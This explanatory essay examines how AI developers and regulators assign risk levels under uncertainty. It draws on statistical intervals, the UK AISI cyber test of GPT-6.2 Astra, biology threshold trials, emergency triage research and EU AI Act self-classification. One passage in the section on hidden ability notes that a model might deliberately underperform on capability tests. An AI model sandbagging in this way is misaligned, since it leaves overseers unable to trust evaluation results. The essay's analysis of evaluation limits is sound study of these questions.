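Suppose that a framework assigns a model to the high level if it can solve at least 50% of a certain kind of task, and the model solves 48 of the 100 tasks in a test. It seems to be below the threshold. But the 100 tasks are a sample from all the tasks the evaluators might have written, and another 100 would have produced a somewhat different score. The usual 95% interval for the model's true success rate is

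p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.48 and n = 100, this is 0.48 ± 0.098, or roughly 38% to 58%. The cut-off lies well inside the interval, so the test has not decided the level. A larger test with the same success rate would narrow the interval, but slowly:

| Tasks solved | 95% interval | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 25 | 28% to 68% | undecided |
| 48 of 100 | 38% to 58% | undecided |
| 192 of 400 | 43% to 53% | undecided |
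| 1,200 of 2,500 | 46.0% to 49.96% | below the threshold, barely |

With 100 tasks, the interval excludes 50% only if the model solves 40 or fewer, or 60 or more. A score from 41 to 59 leaves the level uncertain. A developer that only compares the score with 50 will make mistakes fairly often. For example, a model whose true success rate is 55% belongs at the high level but would score below 50 about 13% of the time.

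The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, which they rarely are. Evaluators may write ten variations on each of ten problems, and a model that solves one variation will probably solve the others. If the results within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the 100 tasks carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 29% to 67%. Running the same 100 tasks again would not help much, because it would reduce the random variation between attempts but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

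### Hidden ability and the "Critical" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra

A model that fails to break into a test network may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have given it poor tools, too little time or a prompt that made it refuse. These testing flaws make models look less capable than they are, so a test score is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate of capability. A model might also hold back deliberately, which evaluators would find difficult to tell apart from inability.

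In November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether OpenAI models could break into a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards so that refusals would not hide their ability. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

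A capability classification can depend on how long evaluators let a model run. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing per run, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, GPT-6 Astra would have failed in more than half of them. A time limit chosen for convenience could therefore have produced an inconclusive score for a model that AISI now places above the threshold.

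Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least about 74% on this network. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so AISI has a sample of one for the part of OpenAI's definition that refers to "many" hardened systems. The evidence is a better fit for the other part, about new kinds of attack on hardened targets, because the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks.

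The result may also overstate the danger. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. Thesis9 concludes that the test does not show that anyone using the public version could break into a real company. That is correct, but it doesn't undermine the Critical rating, which describes what the model could do without safeguards and is used to determine which safeguards it needs. Similarly, a level 1 patient stays level 1 even if treatment is likely to succeed. The setup error and the missing defenders are more serious objections, since an unmonitored network is easier to attack than the hardened targets in OpenAI's definition.

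AISI's support is valuable because AISI does not sell the model. However, OpenAI had announced its own rating about two weeks before AISI published, which weakens that support as evidence of agreement. To test agreement, outside assessors would need to choose a level before they knew the developer's choice.

### Anthropic's biology thresholds and a laboratory trial

The decisions about biology rest on less direct evidence. In the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold, which covers weapons that are not novel. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

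Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, had made a similar complaint several months earlier in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He accepted the safeguard level Anthropic chose for that model, but thought the process behind it was "breaking down" and did not expect it to give reliable answers for Opus 5. On this view, a developer can choose the right level for one model using a method that will fail on the next.

Tests for the higher biology threshold are also hard to design. Evaluators can check a model's advice about a known procedure against an answer key, but no key exists for a novel weapon, and building the weapon to test the design would be unsafe. Evaluators therefore have to rely on experts' opinions of the model's plans, and experts may disagree.

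The most direct way to check the lower threshold is to test whether people accomplish more with a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices in a laboratory to use either AI models or only the internet. Everyone attempted tasks that together represent laboratory work with viruses. About 5.2% of the people with AI models completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

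Written tests had suggested a greater risk. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) asked practical questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. A developer that relied on this test alone might conclude that the model could bring a novice close to expert level. The trial suggests that novices needed manual skill, and the ability to know what to ask and recognise when something had gone wrong, more than they needed written answers.

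However, the trial does not show that the models were harmless. Only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the tasks. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points lower with AI to 6 points higher, so the models could have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. Participants with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit, so the result, like the score of 48 out of 100, is inconclusive.

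The results also apply only to novices using models from mid-2025. People with some training might gain more, since they can already do the manual work and spot bad advice. Developers had released stronger models by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, and the models of December 2026 are stronger still. A laboratory trial takes months to run and analyse, so developers will usually have replaced the tested models before the results appear.

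*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities that could speed up AI research itself are also becoming harder to measure. Good access to the developer does not remove the difficulty. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw confidential internal evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about how to combine it. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so another evaluator could not use the published report to check whether the same evidence leads to the same level.

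### When nobody can rule a threshold out

If a test leaves the level undecided, the developer still has to choose one. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had reached the biology threshold, but it released the model with stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

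There is a good case for this kind of precautionary classification. Incomplete elicitation makes a score just below the cut-off more likely to be too low than too high. Better evidence can take longer to gather than the model stays on the market, as the Hong trial shows. Classifying a model's risk too high is also easier to correct than classifying it too low, because a developer can relax unnecessary safeguards later but cannot undo an attack that its model made possible. Triage nurses follow the same reasoning when they assign level 2 to a suspected ectopic pregnancy.

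The rule also gives a developer that wants the lower level for its model a reason to test it on more tasks. Suppose the model's true success rate is 35%, and the developer may choose the lower level only if the whole interval lies below the 50% cut-off. With 25 tasks, the model must solve seven or fewer, which happens about 30% of the time. With 100 tasks, it must solve 40 or fewer, which happens about 88% of the time. If the rule instead required proof that a model had crossed the threshold, a developer could avoid the high level by running a test too small to prove this.

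The objection is that "we cannot rule it out" describes the evaluators' knowledge rather than the model. As tests become less informative, more models will qualify for the high level, until it includes every capable model and no longer helps identify which ones need the most attention. Emergency departments would have the same problem if nurses put every patient with an unclear diagnosis at level 2. Unnecessary safeguards also do harm, for example by blocking legitimate questions from biologists. The Hong trial partly supports this objection because developers had placed models of that generation at the higher level as a precaution, and the trial found no clear benefit to novices. But it was too small to show that the precaution was unnecessary.

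The objection is stronger for thresholds with more severe consequences. A false alarm is tolerable if it only adds filters on biology questions, but it would do much more harm if it halted a model's development. A developer that had to stop whenever evaluators were unsure might never be able to continue. As with any cut-off, how much doubt should be enough to trigger the threshold depends on how harmful a false alarm would be compared with a missed risk.

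Developers could avoid some of the loss of information by recording why they assigned a model its level. A model that broke into a hardened network in all twelve attempts and a model that scored 48 out of 100 may both need strict safeguards for now. The first has "reached" the threshold, while the second is "not ruled out" and further testing could lower its level. If developers published only the level, a regulator could not tell whether tests had shown a dangerous capability or had been inconclusive.

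## Missed risks, false alarms and where to set the cut-off

A missed risk and a false alarm rarely do equal harm. Taking a patient with a sprained ankle to a specialist trauma centre uses up some of the centre's time, but a patient with internal bleeding who is taken to a hospital that can't operate may die. Anyone who sets a cut-off therefore has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss.

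Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm (a "false positive"), C_FN the cost of a miss (a "false negative"), and p the probability that a system is truly high-risk. Putting the system in the high level has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it is a mistake only if the system is not high-risk. Putting it in the low level has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The high level is the better choice when

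p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which is the same as

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed risk and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off is a 50% chance that the system is high-risk. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%. A system with a 10% chance of being high-risk then belongs in the high level, although it probably isn't high-risk.

The harm caused by a miss includes only the harm that the high level's safeguards would have prevented. If the safeguards would have stopped half of the total harm, the miss is responsible for that half. If they would have stopped none of it, there is no reason to flag the system.

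This reasoning comes from medicine. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds, because a doctor who is unsure whether to treat a patient can also order another test. Below the lower threshold the doctor should withhold treatment, above the upper one the doctor should treat without testing, and in between the doctor should test. For AI systems, the extra test is a full assessment. Suppose a full assessment always gives the right answer, its burden is a fifth as bad as a false alarm, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A full assessment is then the best choice for any system whose probability of being high-risk is between 1% and 80%. If a questionnaire's only possible results are "high-risk" and "not high-risk", many systems that should get a full assessment are classified without one.

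### A portfolio of 1,000 systems

Questionnaires rarely give a probability, so people choosing one have to weigh how many high-risk systems it misses against how many false alarms it produces. Suppose a company has 1,000 AI systems, 100 of them high-risk, and uses a questionnaire with 82% sensitivity and 82% specificity, roughly the pooled figures for predicting intensive care with the Emergency Severity Index. The questionnaire would identify 82 of the high-risk systems and miss 18. It would also flag 162 of the other 900, so only 82 of its 244 flags, about a third, would be correct.

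A stricter questionnaire, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, misses only 5 high-risk systems but falsely flags 360 others. It catches 13 more high-risk systems than the first questionnaire but raises 198 more false alarms, or about 15 for each extra catch. It is therefore better only if a miss does more harm than about 15 false alarms. If a miss does as much harm as 20 false alarms, the stricter questionnaire's errors are equivalent to 460 false alarms, against 522 for the first. If a miss is only as harmful as 10, the first questionnaire is better, with a total of 342 against 410.

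The result changes a great deal if only 1% of the systems are high-risk:

| Base rate | Questionnaire (sensitivity/specificity) | Missed | Falsely flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% / 82% | 18 | 162 | 34% |
| 10% | 95% / 60% | 5 | 360 | 21% |
| 1% | 82% / 82% | 1.8 | 178 | 4.4% |
| 1% | 95% / 60% | 0.5 | 396 | 2.3% |

At the 1% base rate, the stricter questionnaire produces about 168 extra false alarms for each extra catch. If one miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the company would do slightly better to flag nothing than to use the first questionnaire. Flagging nothing would miss all 10 high-risk systems, which is equivalent to 200 false alarms, while the first questionnaire's mistakes are equivalent to about 214. The formula gives the same answer, because a system flagged by the first questionnaire has only a 4.4% chance of being high-risk, which is below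 the 4.8% cut-off.

The next table shows which policy does the least total harm, depending on how many false alarms are as harmful as one miss.

| Cheapest policy | Cost ratio, 10% base rate | Cost ratio, 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | below 2 | below 22 |
| Questionnaire with 82% / 82% | 2 to 15 | 22 to 168 |
| Questionnaire with 95% / 60% | 15 to 108 | 168 to 1,188 |
| Flag everything | above 108 | above 1,188 |

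Choosing a questionnaire therefore requires estimating both the base rate of high-risk systems and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The European Commission's and appliedAI's estimates of the base rate together range from 5% to 58%. At 18%, the low end of appliedAI's range, the stricter questionnaire is better once a miss is about eight times as bad as a false alarm.

### Explicit targets in trauma care

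Trauma care is one of the few fields to have set numerical targets for both missed cases and false alarms. Ambulance crews use field triage to decide which injured people need a trauma centre and which can go to an ordinary hospital. According to *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022), US trauma systems aim to take no more than 5% of seriously injured patients to the wrong kind of hospital, and no more than 35% of patients with lesser injuries to a trauma centre. These targets correspond to a sensitivity of at least 95% and a specificity of at least 65%. The limit on missed cases is stricter because more patients die when serious injuries are missed. In one large study, seriously injured adults were 20% less likely to die in hospital if they were treated at a top-level trauma centre.

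Trauma systems generally meet their target for overtriage but miss the one for undertriage, which was supposed to take priority. A review cited by Newgard and colleagues found overtriage of 12 to 31% and undertriage of 14 to 34%. Half of seriously injured older adults in the US are treated outside trauma centres.

The targets may be too high for any quick procedure to meet. *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* (Fuller, Baird and colleagues, 2026) applied 22 triage tools to the ambulance records of 2,607 injured adults in England. The most sensitive tool caught 72% of the major trauma cases, with a specificity of 76%. The researchers scored the tools mechanically, and paramedics who add their own judgement probably catch more cases, with slightly lower specificity.

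Even a tool that just met both targets would mostly raise false alarms, because only about 3% of the injured patients in the English study had major trauma. Out of 1,000 patients, it would flag 29 of the 31 with major trauma for a trauma centre, along with 339 without it, so only 8% of its flags would be right.

The overtriage target is also easy to misread because overtriage rates, like the undertriage rates in California, depend on which patients researchers count. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) covers 281,268 injured adults in Ontario. It found that 12.3% of patients with minor injuries went to a trauma centre, well within the American target, but 52.9% of patients who arrived directly at a trauma centre had minor injuries.

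Undertriage in Ontario was 63.5%, more than twelve times the target. Triage decisions did not cause all of it, because some patients made their own way to hospital and about a tenth of the population lives too far from a trauma centre.

### Whether the targets are worth their cost

Economic studies suggest that the 95% sensitivity target is too expensive. *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries* (Pollard, Fuller and colleagues, 2022) simulated an English trauma system with nine possible tools. It measured benefits in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year of life in full health. English health authorities usually pay £20,000 to £30,000 for one.

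At £20,000, the best tool had a sensitivity of 28% and a specificity of 89%, compared with 88% and 63% for the best tool at £30,000. For every 100,000 patients, switching from the first tool to the second would send about 3,600 additional severely injured people to a trauma centre, along with about 22,500 additional people with lesser injuries, or roughly six for each extra severe case. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on the price officials choose, and both prices are within their normal range. It also depends on whether moderately injured patients benefit from a trauma centre, which is unknown. If they do, the best tool may be one that sends nearly everybody there.

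Fuller and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They calculated each tool's "net benefit", which is the share of patients it correctly flags as having major trauma minus the share it falsely flags, with false flags weighted by their harm relative to the benefit of a correct one. A tool with 37% sensitivity and 95% specificity was best for anyone willing to accept between 6 and 16 false alarms for each true case. That tool misses nearly two-thirds of major trauma cases, but the more sensitive tools would have sent many more people to trauma centres unnecessarily.

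The same arithmetic applies to a single question. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* examines a Swiss hospital's criteria for calling its trauma team. Dropping the criterion that covered all car and truck passengers after certain accidents would have avoided 257 false alarms and caused 8 more misses, or about 32 false alarms avoided per extra miss. Another criterion called the team for patients who scored below 14 on a 15-point scale of consciousness. Lowering that cut-off to 9 would have avoided only 28 false alarms and caused 9 more misses, or about 3 per extra miss. If one miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the hospital should drop the first criterion and keep the second unchanged. Anyone writing an AI questionnaire could test each question this way, once they have cases with known answers.

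### When false alarms delay the urgent cases

A false alarm wastes resources. If those resources are scarce, it can also hurt people, because patients who don't need urgent care delay treatment for those who do.

*Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings* (Frykberg, 2002) compared ten bombings or groups of bombings. On average, 53% of the survivors sent for immediate care were not critically injured, a share known as the overtriage rate. The death rate among the critically injured rose with overtriage, with a correlation of 0.92. Overtriage was 8% after the Guildford pub bombings, where none of the critically injured died, and 80% after the 1983 attack on the US Marine barracks in Beirut, where 37% of them died.

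The correlation is striking but doesn't prove that overtriage killed anyone. Some of the death rates are based on very few patients. At the Old Bailey in London, for example, only four people were critically injured, so one death produced a rate of 25%. Beirut had no suitable hospital nearby, so everyone had to be evacuated, which raised overtriage. Six of the seven critically injured people who died there had waited more than six hours for rescue and treatment. The isolated location could therefore explain both the overtriage rate and the death rate.

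Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong (2007), in *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?*, simulated the flow of casualties through a trauma system and found that overtriage could raise deaths, lower them or have a mixed effect. The number of critical patients relative to treatment places mattered more than overtriage did. Overtriage can do harm when capacity is low, but Hupert said in NewYork-Presbyterian's *Triage Study Challenges Notions of Emergency Medical Response to Disaster* that it "may actually be a good thing" when capacity is ample, because it brings more people into emergency care.

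Frykberg and three other surgeons, including Armstrong and Hammond, objected in a reply with the same main title. They said the simulation assumed an orderly queue of casualties, which almost never happens in a real disaster. But they reported that hospitals had coped better with overtriage in more recent attacks. Both sides agree that false alarms become dangerous at some point as capacity runs out. According to *‘Endless variation on a theme’*, some British ambulance services revised their triage tools during the Covid-19 pandemic to keep trauma centres from being overwhelmed.

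A shortage of qualified reviewers could have the same effect on AI regulation. In the earlier example, a company has 1,000 systems, of which 100 are high-risk. If its reviewers can properly examine only 200 flagged systems a year, chosen at random, the choice of questionnaire affects how many high-risk systems they reach. The first questionnaire flags 244 systems, 82 of them high-risk, and the reviewers would examine about 67 of those 82. The stricter one flags 455, 95 of them high-risk, and they would examine only about 42 of those 95. The more sensitive questionnaire would therefore leave more high-risk systems unexamined. The company could avoid this by hiring more reviewers or by examining the most worrying systems first, but ranking systems requires more information than a yes-or-no flag.

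### What a false alarm costs an AI company

The available estimates of compliance costs are disputed and date from 2021 and 2022, before the AI Act was final. The law firm Cooley notes that the July 2026 amendment added simplification measures, so current costs may be lower.

The main dispute was over the quality management system, the documented procedures that a provider of high-risk AI must maintain. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included it in an estimate of the Act's costs. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) puts the cost of setting one up at hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff had left it out and called including it "misleading", because most companies that make AI systems already have one. Either side may be right, depending on the company. A medical device maker probably has one, while a start-up that sells recruitment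 software may have to build one from nothing. The set-up cost also arises mainly once, so a company's first high-risk classification may cost far more than later ones.

The website State of AI says compliance can cost a small firm up to €400,000 per high-risk system, and attributes the figure to the think tank's 2021 re-analysis of the Commission's numbers. This is an upper estimate from a critic of the law. If every false alarm cost that much, the stricter questionnaire's 198 extra false alarms would cost about €79 million, or €6.1 million for each additional high-risk system it caught. If the companies already had most of the procedures and each false alarm cost €40,000, the cost per additional system caught would fall to about €610,000.

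People who worry most about false alarms point to small firms and lost investment. Intellera (2022) studied what the Act would cost small and medium-sized companies and warned that high compliance costs could easily cripple them. It still argued that better regulation was the only way to achieve trustworthy AI, and it did not oppose the law. False alarms can also hurt the public, for example if a company drops a useful product rather than pay to comply.

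### What a missed system costs

The harm from a missed risk is even harder to estimate, because nobody can observe what safeguards would have prevented. Trauma researchers have this problem even though they have records of who died. *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents* cites an earlier study in which the death rate was 30% among patients who should have had a full trauma team but did not get one, and 21% among those who got one. In the paper's own data, none of the undertriaged patients died. The two groups in the earlier study may also have differed in ways other than their treatment.

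For AI, the best evidence of what a missed risk costs comes from individual disasters. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to help select childcare-benefit claims for checks, and wrongly demanded money back from tens of thousands of parents. The government resigned over the affair in 2021, and the state has promised recognised victims at least €30,000 each. Even 20,000 such payments would total €600 million, the cost of 1,500 false alarms at €400,000 each. But harsh benefit rules and officials' decisions caused much of the damage, so a correct risk classification might have prevented only part of it.

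Most missed systems will never cause anything comparable. The average harm from a miss therefore depends largely on how often rare disasters happen, and a few years of incident records are not enough to estimate that. This is one reason people who fear missed risks, such as critics of the decision to move AI safety components in machinery out of the Act's high-risk rules, want the law to err on the side of caution. The same concern leads developers to apply safeguards to the most capable general-purpose models when test results are inconclusive, because the feared harm is a catastrophe.

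### Who pays for each mistake

The company bears the burden of most false alarms, while most missed risks harm the people affected by a system. Under the AI Act, the provider classifies its own product, so the person who answers the questionnaire may weigh the two errors very differently from the public.

According to State of AI, a small firm with annual revenue of €50 million could be fined at most €1.5 million, or 3% of its revenue, for breaching a provider's duties. Suppose that complying would cost €400,000, and that the firm sees a 10% chance of getting caught if it wrongly claims a low risk level. Its expected fine is at most €150,000, so it would save money by claiming the low level even if it were certain the system was high-risk. The expected fine would exceed the cost of compliance only if the chance of getting caught were above about 27%. This leaves out lawsuits, lost customers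 and the cost of complying later under orders, and many firms obey the law without calculating this. Still, a regulator cannot assume that a provider who is unsure will choose the higher level.

In English trauma care, the same health service pays for unnecessary care and is responsible for the patients it misses, so officials can compare the two errors on one scale, as Pollard and colleagues did. With AI systems, no single organisation bears the consequences of both errors, so a regulator has to decide on everyone's behalf how heavily to weigh a missed risk against a false alarm.

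### One ratio for every use

A single ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm is unlikely to suit every use on the AI Act's list. The duties are largely the same for all of them, so the harm from a false alarm varies less than the harm from a miss. Missing software that ranks applicants for an evening course might do as much harm as five false alarms, while missing software that controls the pressure in a city's gas network might do as much as 200. The cut-offs would then be about 17% and 0.5%. A single cut-off of 4.8% for both would flag too many systems of the first kind and too few of the second.

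There is still a practical case for keeping one ratio. Fuller and colleagues found that triage tools performed differently for older patients and for stab wounds than for other cases, but warned that having separate tools would probably discourage paramedics from using them. Separate AI questionnaires would also give providers a reason to argue that their product belongs in the more lenient group. A regulator could ask everyone the same questions and vary only the cut-off by area of use. Providers would have less to learn, although they could still dispute which area applies.

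The regulator should publish whichever ratio it chooses, so that critics who think the questionnaire is too strict or too lenient have something specific to dispute. The triage tools reviewed in *‘Endless variation on a theme’* had no stated target for the balance between the two errors, and neither Article 6 nor the US "high-impact" test gives one for AI.

The two sides may not need to agree on exactly how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. With a 10% base rate, someone who says 20 and someone who says 100 should both prefer the stricter of the two questionnaires above, while someone who says 5 should prefer the other. Some of the dispute is about facts rather than values. Mueller told ITIF that the argument over costs "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk". Two people who both say 20 should choose different policies if one believes 10% of systems are high-risk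 and the other believes 1% are.

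## Whether triage results predict the accuracy of AI risk questionnaires

Nobody appears to have measured how often an AI risk questionnaire puts real products at the right level. Until someone does, emergency triage offers the nearest figures, because researchers have compared triage levels with what happened to millions of patients. The argument from triage to AI has four steps:

1. Both tasks sort very different cases into a few levels, using little information.
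2. Nurses train in triage scales that experts have revised for decades, yet they still give too low a level to about a fifth to a third of the most serious cases.
3. People who use AI questionnaires have less training, and researchers have tested the questionnaires much less.
4. AI questionnaires will therefore probably do no better than triage scales.

The conclusion follows only if classifying an AI system is not much easier than judging a patient. An untrained person can sort coins more accurately than a trained doctor can predict heart attacks. Someone could therefore accept the first three steps and still expect AI questionnaires to be more accurate than triage.

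### The same scale, used on children

Hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) for both adults and children, so comparing the two groups tests how well accuracy figures transfer. Sax and colleagues found that nurses in 21 Californian hospitals chose the right level for about 68% of adults. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024), also by Sax and colleagues, covers 1,016,816 visits by children to the same hospitals in the same years. Nurses chose the right level in only 34.1% of these visits. The level was too high in 58.5% and too low in 7.4%, whereas it was too low for 3.3% of adults.

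An earlier test of agreement gave little indication of this. Nurses had reached a weighted kappa of 0.77 on written cases about children, although *Aspects of triage for infants* notes that they were less consistent for babies under one than for older children, and less consistent for illnesses than for injuries.

Much of the gap between adults and children may come from how the researchers scored the levels. Nurses put more than 90% of the children at level 3, 4 or 5, according to MDedge's *How Common Is Pediatric Emergency Mistriage?*, so they overtriaged fewer than 10% to level 1 or 2. At least four-fifths of the overtriage must therefore have been at levels 3 and 4, which depend mainly on the resources the nurse expects the child to need. If a nurse expects a feverish child to need a blood test and the doctor gives only oral medicine, the nurse's level 4 counts as too high. Filling in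 an AI questionnaire involves no comparable prediction, so this kind of error is weak evidence about the questionnaire's accuracy.

A better comparison would be the share of critically ill children whom nurses put at level 1 or 2. Sax and colleagues describe the ESI's sensitivity for these children as "poor".

The SGEM is a podcast that critiques emergency medicine research. Its review *Are ESI Levels Accurate for Triage of Pediatric Patients?* (2025) accepts that the ESI often assigns children the wrong triage level but doubts the reported error rate, partly because other doctors might define undertriage and overtriage differently.

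A second analysis, of more than a million children's visits to the same hospitals in the same period, supports the doubt. Kaiser Permanente's *Current emergency room methods often overtriage children* reports the same overtriage rate, 58.5%, but an undertriage rate of 4.3% instead of 7.4%, probably because the researchers defined undertriage differently.

The ESI can also fail for a particular kind of complaint. ALiEM's *Mistriaging of Pediatric Mental Health Conditions with ESI* summarises a 2026 study of children's behavioural health visits in which nurses put 83.5% of the children at level 2. When most patients get the same level, the scale does little to help a department decide whom to see first. An AI questionnaire that works well for hiring software might similarly fail to separate dangerous medical chatbots from harmless ones.

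The results for children support the argument's pessimism, since a scale that experts had refined for years did badly on patients only somewhat different from those it classified best. But they also weaken any precise forecast, because if the adult figures were a poor guide to children in the same hospitals, they are hardly a basis for predicting that an AI questionnaire will miss 20% or 34% of high-risk systems.

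### Time, documents and legal categories

There is good reason to expect AI classification to be more accurate than triage, but only if the person answering the questionnaire uses the extra time available. A company can study its own AI system for weeks, test it and question the engineers who built it, while a triage nurse has a few minutes with each patient. An employee who answers from memory is in much the same position as the nurse. The online respondents in the CSET experiment spent about 11 minutes on three to five systems.

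The person classifying a system may also have little access to the people who built it. US public agencies buy most of their AI from outside vendors and depend on what the vendors tell them. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied a form with 23 open questions that a coalition of US state and local governments asks vendors to complete. They reviewed 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who write or use them.

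Agencies wanted the forms to help them assess risk, while vendors often treated them as marketing or as a minor obligation. Many answers lacked the detail about design, testing and oversight that an agency would need. Vendors worried about legal exposure and about helping competitors. The coalition mainly checked the forms for completeness, not accuracy. Kuehnert and colleagues also cite earlier research, based on records requests to 42 US agencies, that found the agencies could not get basic facts about their own systems, such as what data the vendor had used for training.

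These forms are voluntary and often public, so a regulator that can demand confidential documents, and fine a company for withholding them, would probably get better answers. But it will use that power on a small number of systems. For the rest, the quick questionnaire depends on what the provider chooses to write.

Another reason for optimism is that a provider can often determine a system's legal category by checking whether its use is on a list, whereas a nurse has to predict whether a patient will get worse. The AI Act's list, for example, includes software that ranks job applicants but not spam filters.

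The advantage disappears when a provider claims the Article 6(3) exemption, because it then has to judge whether the system poses a significant risk of harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* points out that neither the Commission's 2021 impact assessment nor its 2025 guidelines set out a specific method for calculating risk. The provider therefore has to predict the risk without a set procedure. It may also get less feedback than a hospital, which usually knows within a day or two whether a patient needed intensive care.

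So classifying an AI system is probably easier than triage when the system is clearly on or off the list, but no easier when it is borderline. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

### What training and testing add

The third step of the argument is largely true, but the gap in formal training is smaller than it sounds. Some nurses in the Californian study of children had as little as four hours of triage training, according to the SGEM. Nurses' larger advantage is practice, since a triage nurse may use the scale dozens of times in a shift, while a product manager may complete an AI questionnaire once a year.

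It is less certain that practice makes people more accurate. In the test of 87 nurses from three countries, the more experienced nurses matched the answer key no more often than the others. If experience adds little, the inexperience of people who classify AI systems is a weaker reason for pessimism than the lack of testing. The ESI's developers have revised it several times, partly in response to reports from hospitals, but nobody has yet corrected an AI questionnaire using a comparable record of its mistakes.

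Even if AI risk questionnaires missed the same share of serious cases as hospital triage, the consequences could differ. Kaiser Permanente reports that undertriaged adults waited longer for their first tests and treatment but had no higher risk of death, probably because staff examined them again later. If AI systems aren't reassessed in a similar way, a miss rate that hospitals can tolerate may be too high for AI.

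### When the provider chooses its own level

The comparison so far assumes that the person choosing the level wants to get it right. Triage nurses mostly do, but a company that classifies its own product has a financial reason to choose the low level. Its mistakes will therefore tend to understate the risk, and triage studies cannot show how often it will make them.

#### The Article 6(3) exemption

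In November 2025, the Commission proposed dropping the duty to register exempted systems in the public EU database. Civil society groups objected in an open letter, Access Now's *A call to EU legislators*, that authorities would not know how many companies had exempted themselves. The copy published by epicenter.works adds that such companies could undercut responsible competitors. Parliament and the Council restored the duty, but according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers will register less information than the original law required.

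There appears to be no count yet of providers that have used the exemption, since the high-risk duties have not started. Even a complete register would miss some self-classifications, because a provider registers an exemption only after accepting that its product has a listed use. If a company describes its CV-ranking tool as a document search engine and decides that the list does not cover it, the company registers nothing. Authorities could use the register to find weak exemptions but would need another way to find that company.

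#### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves companies to decide whether it applies to them. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Because coverage depends on how the employer uses the tool, two employers with the same software could correctly give different answers about whether the law applies.

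For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). The researchers do not call the other employers violators, because some may not have used a covered tool, may have decided that the law did not apply, or may have done an audit and kept it private. They use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report breaks the law.

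The sensitivity of self-classification, or the share of covered employers it identified, is very uncertain. Suppose employers posted a report whenever they thought the law covered them. If the law covered 10% of the 391 employers, about 39, then self-classification identified 18 of 39, or 46%. If it covered half of them, the sensitivity was 9%, and if it covered only the 18 that posted reports, 100%. The number of reports alone is not enough to tell which is correct.

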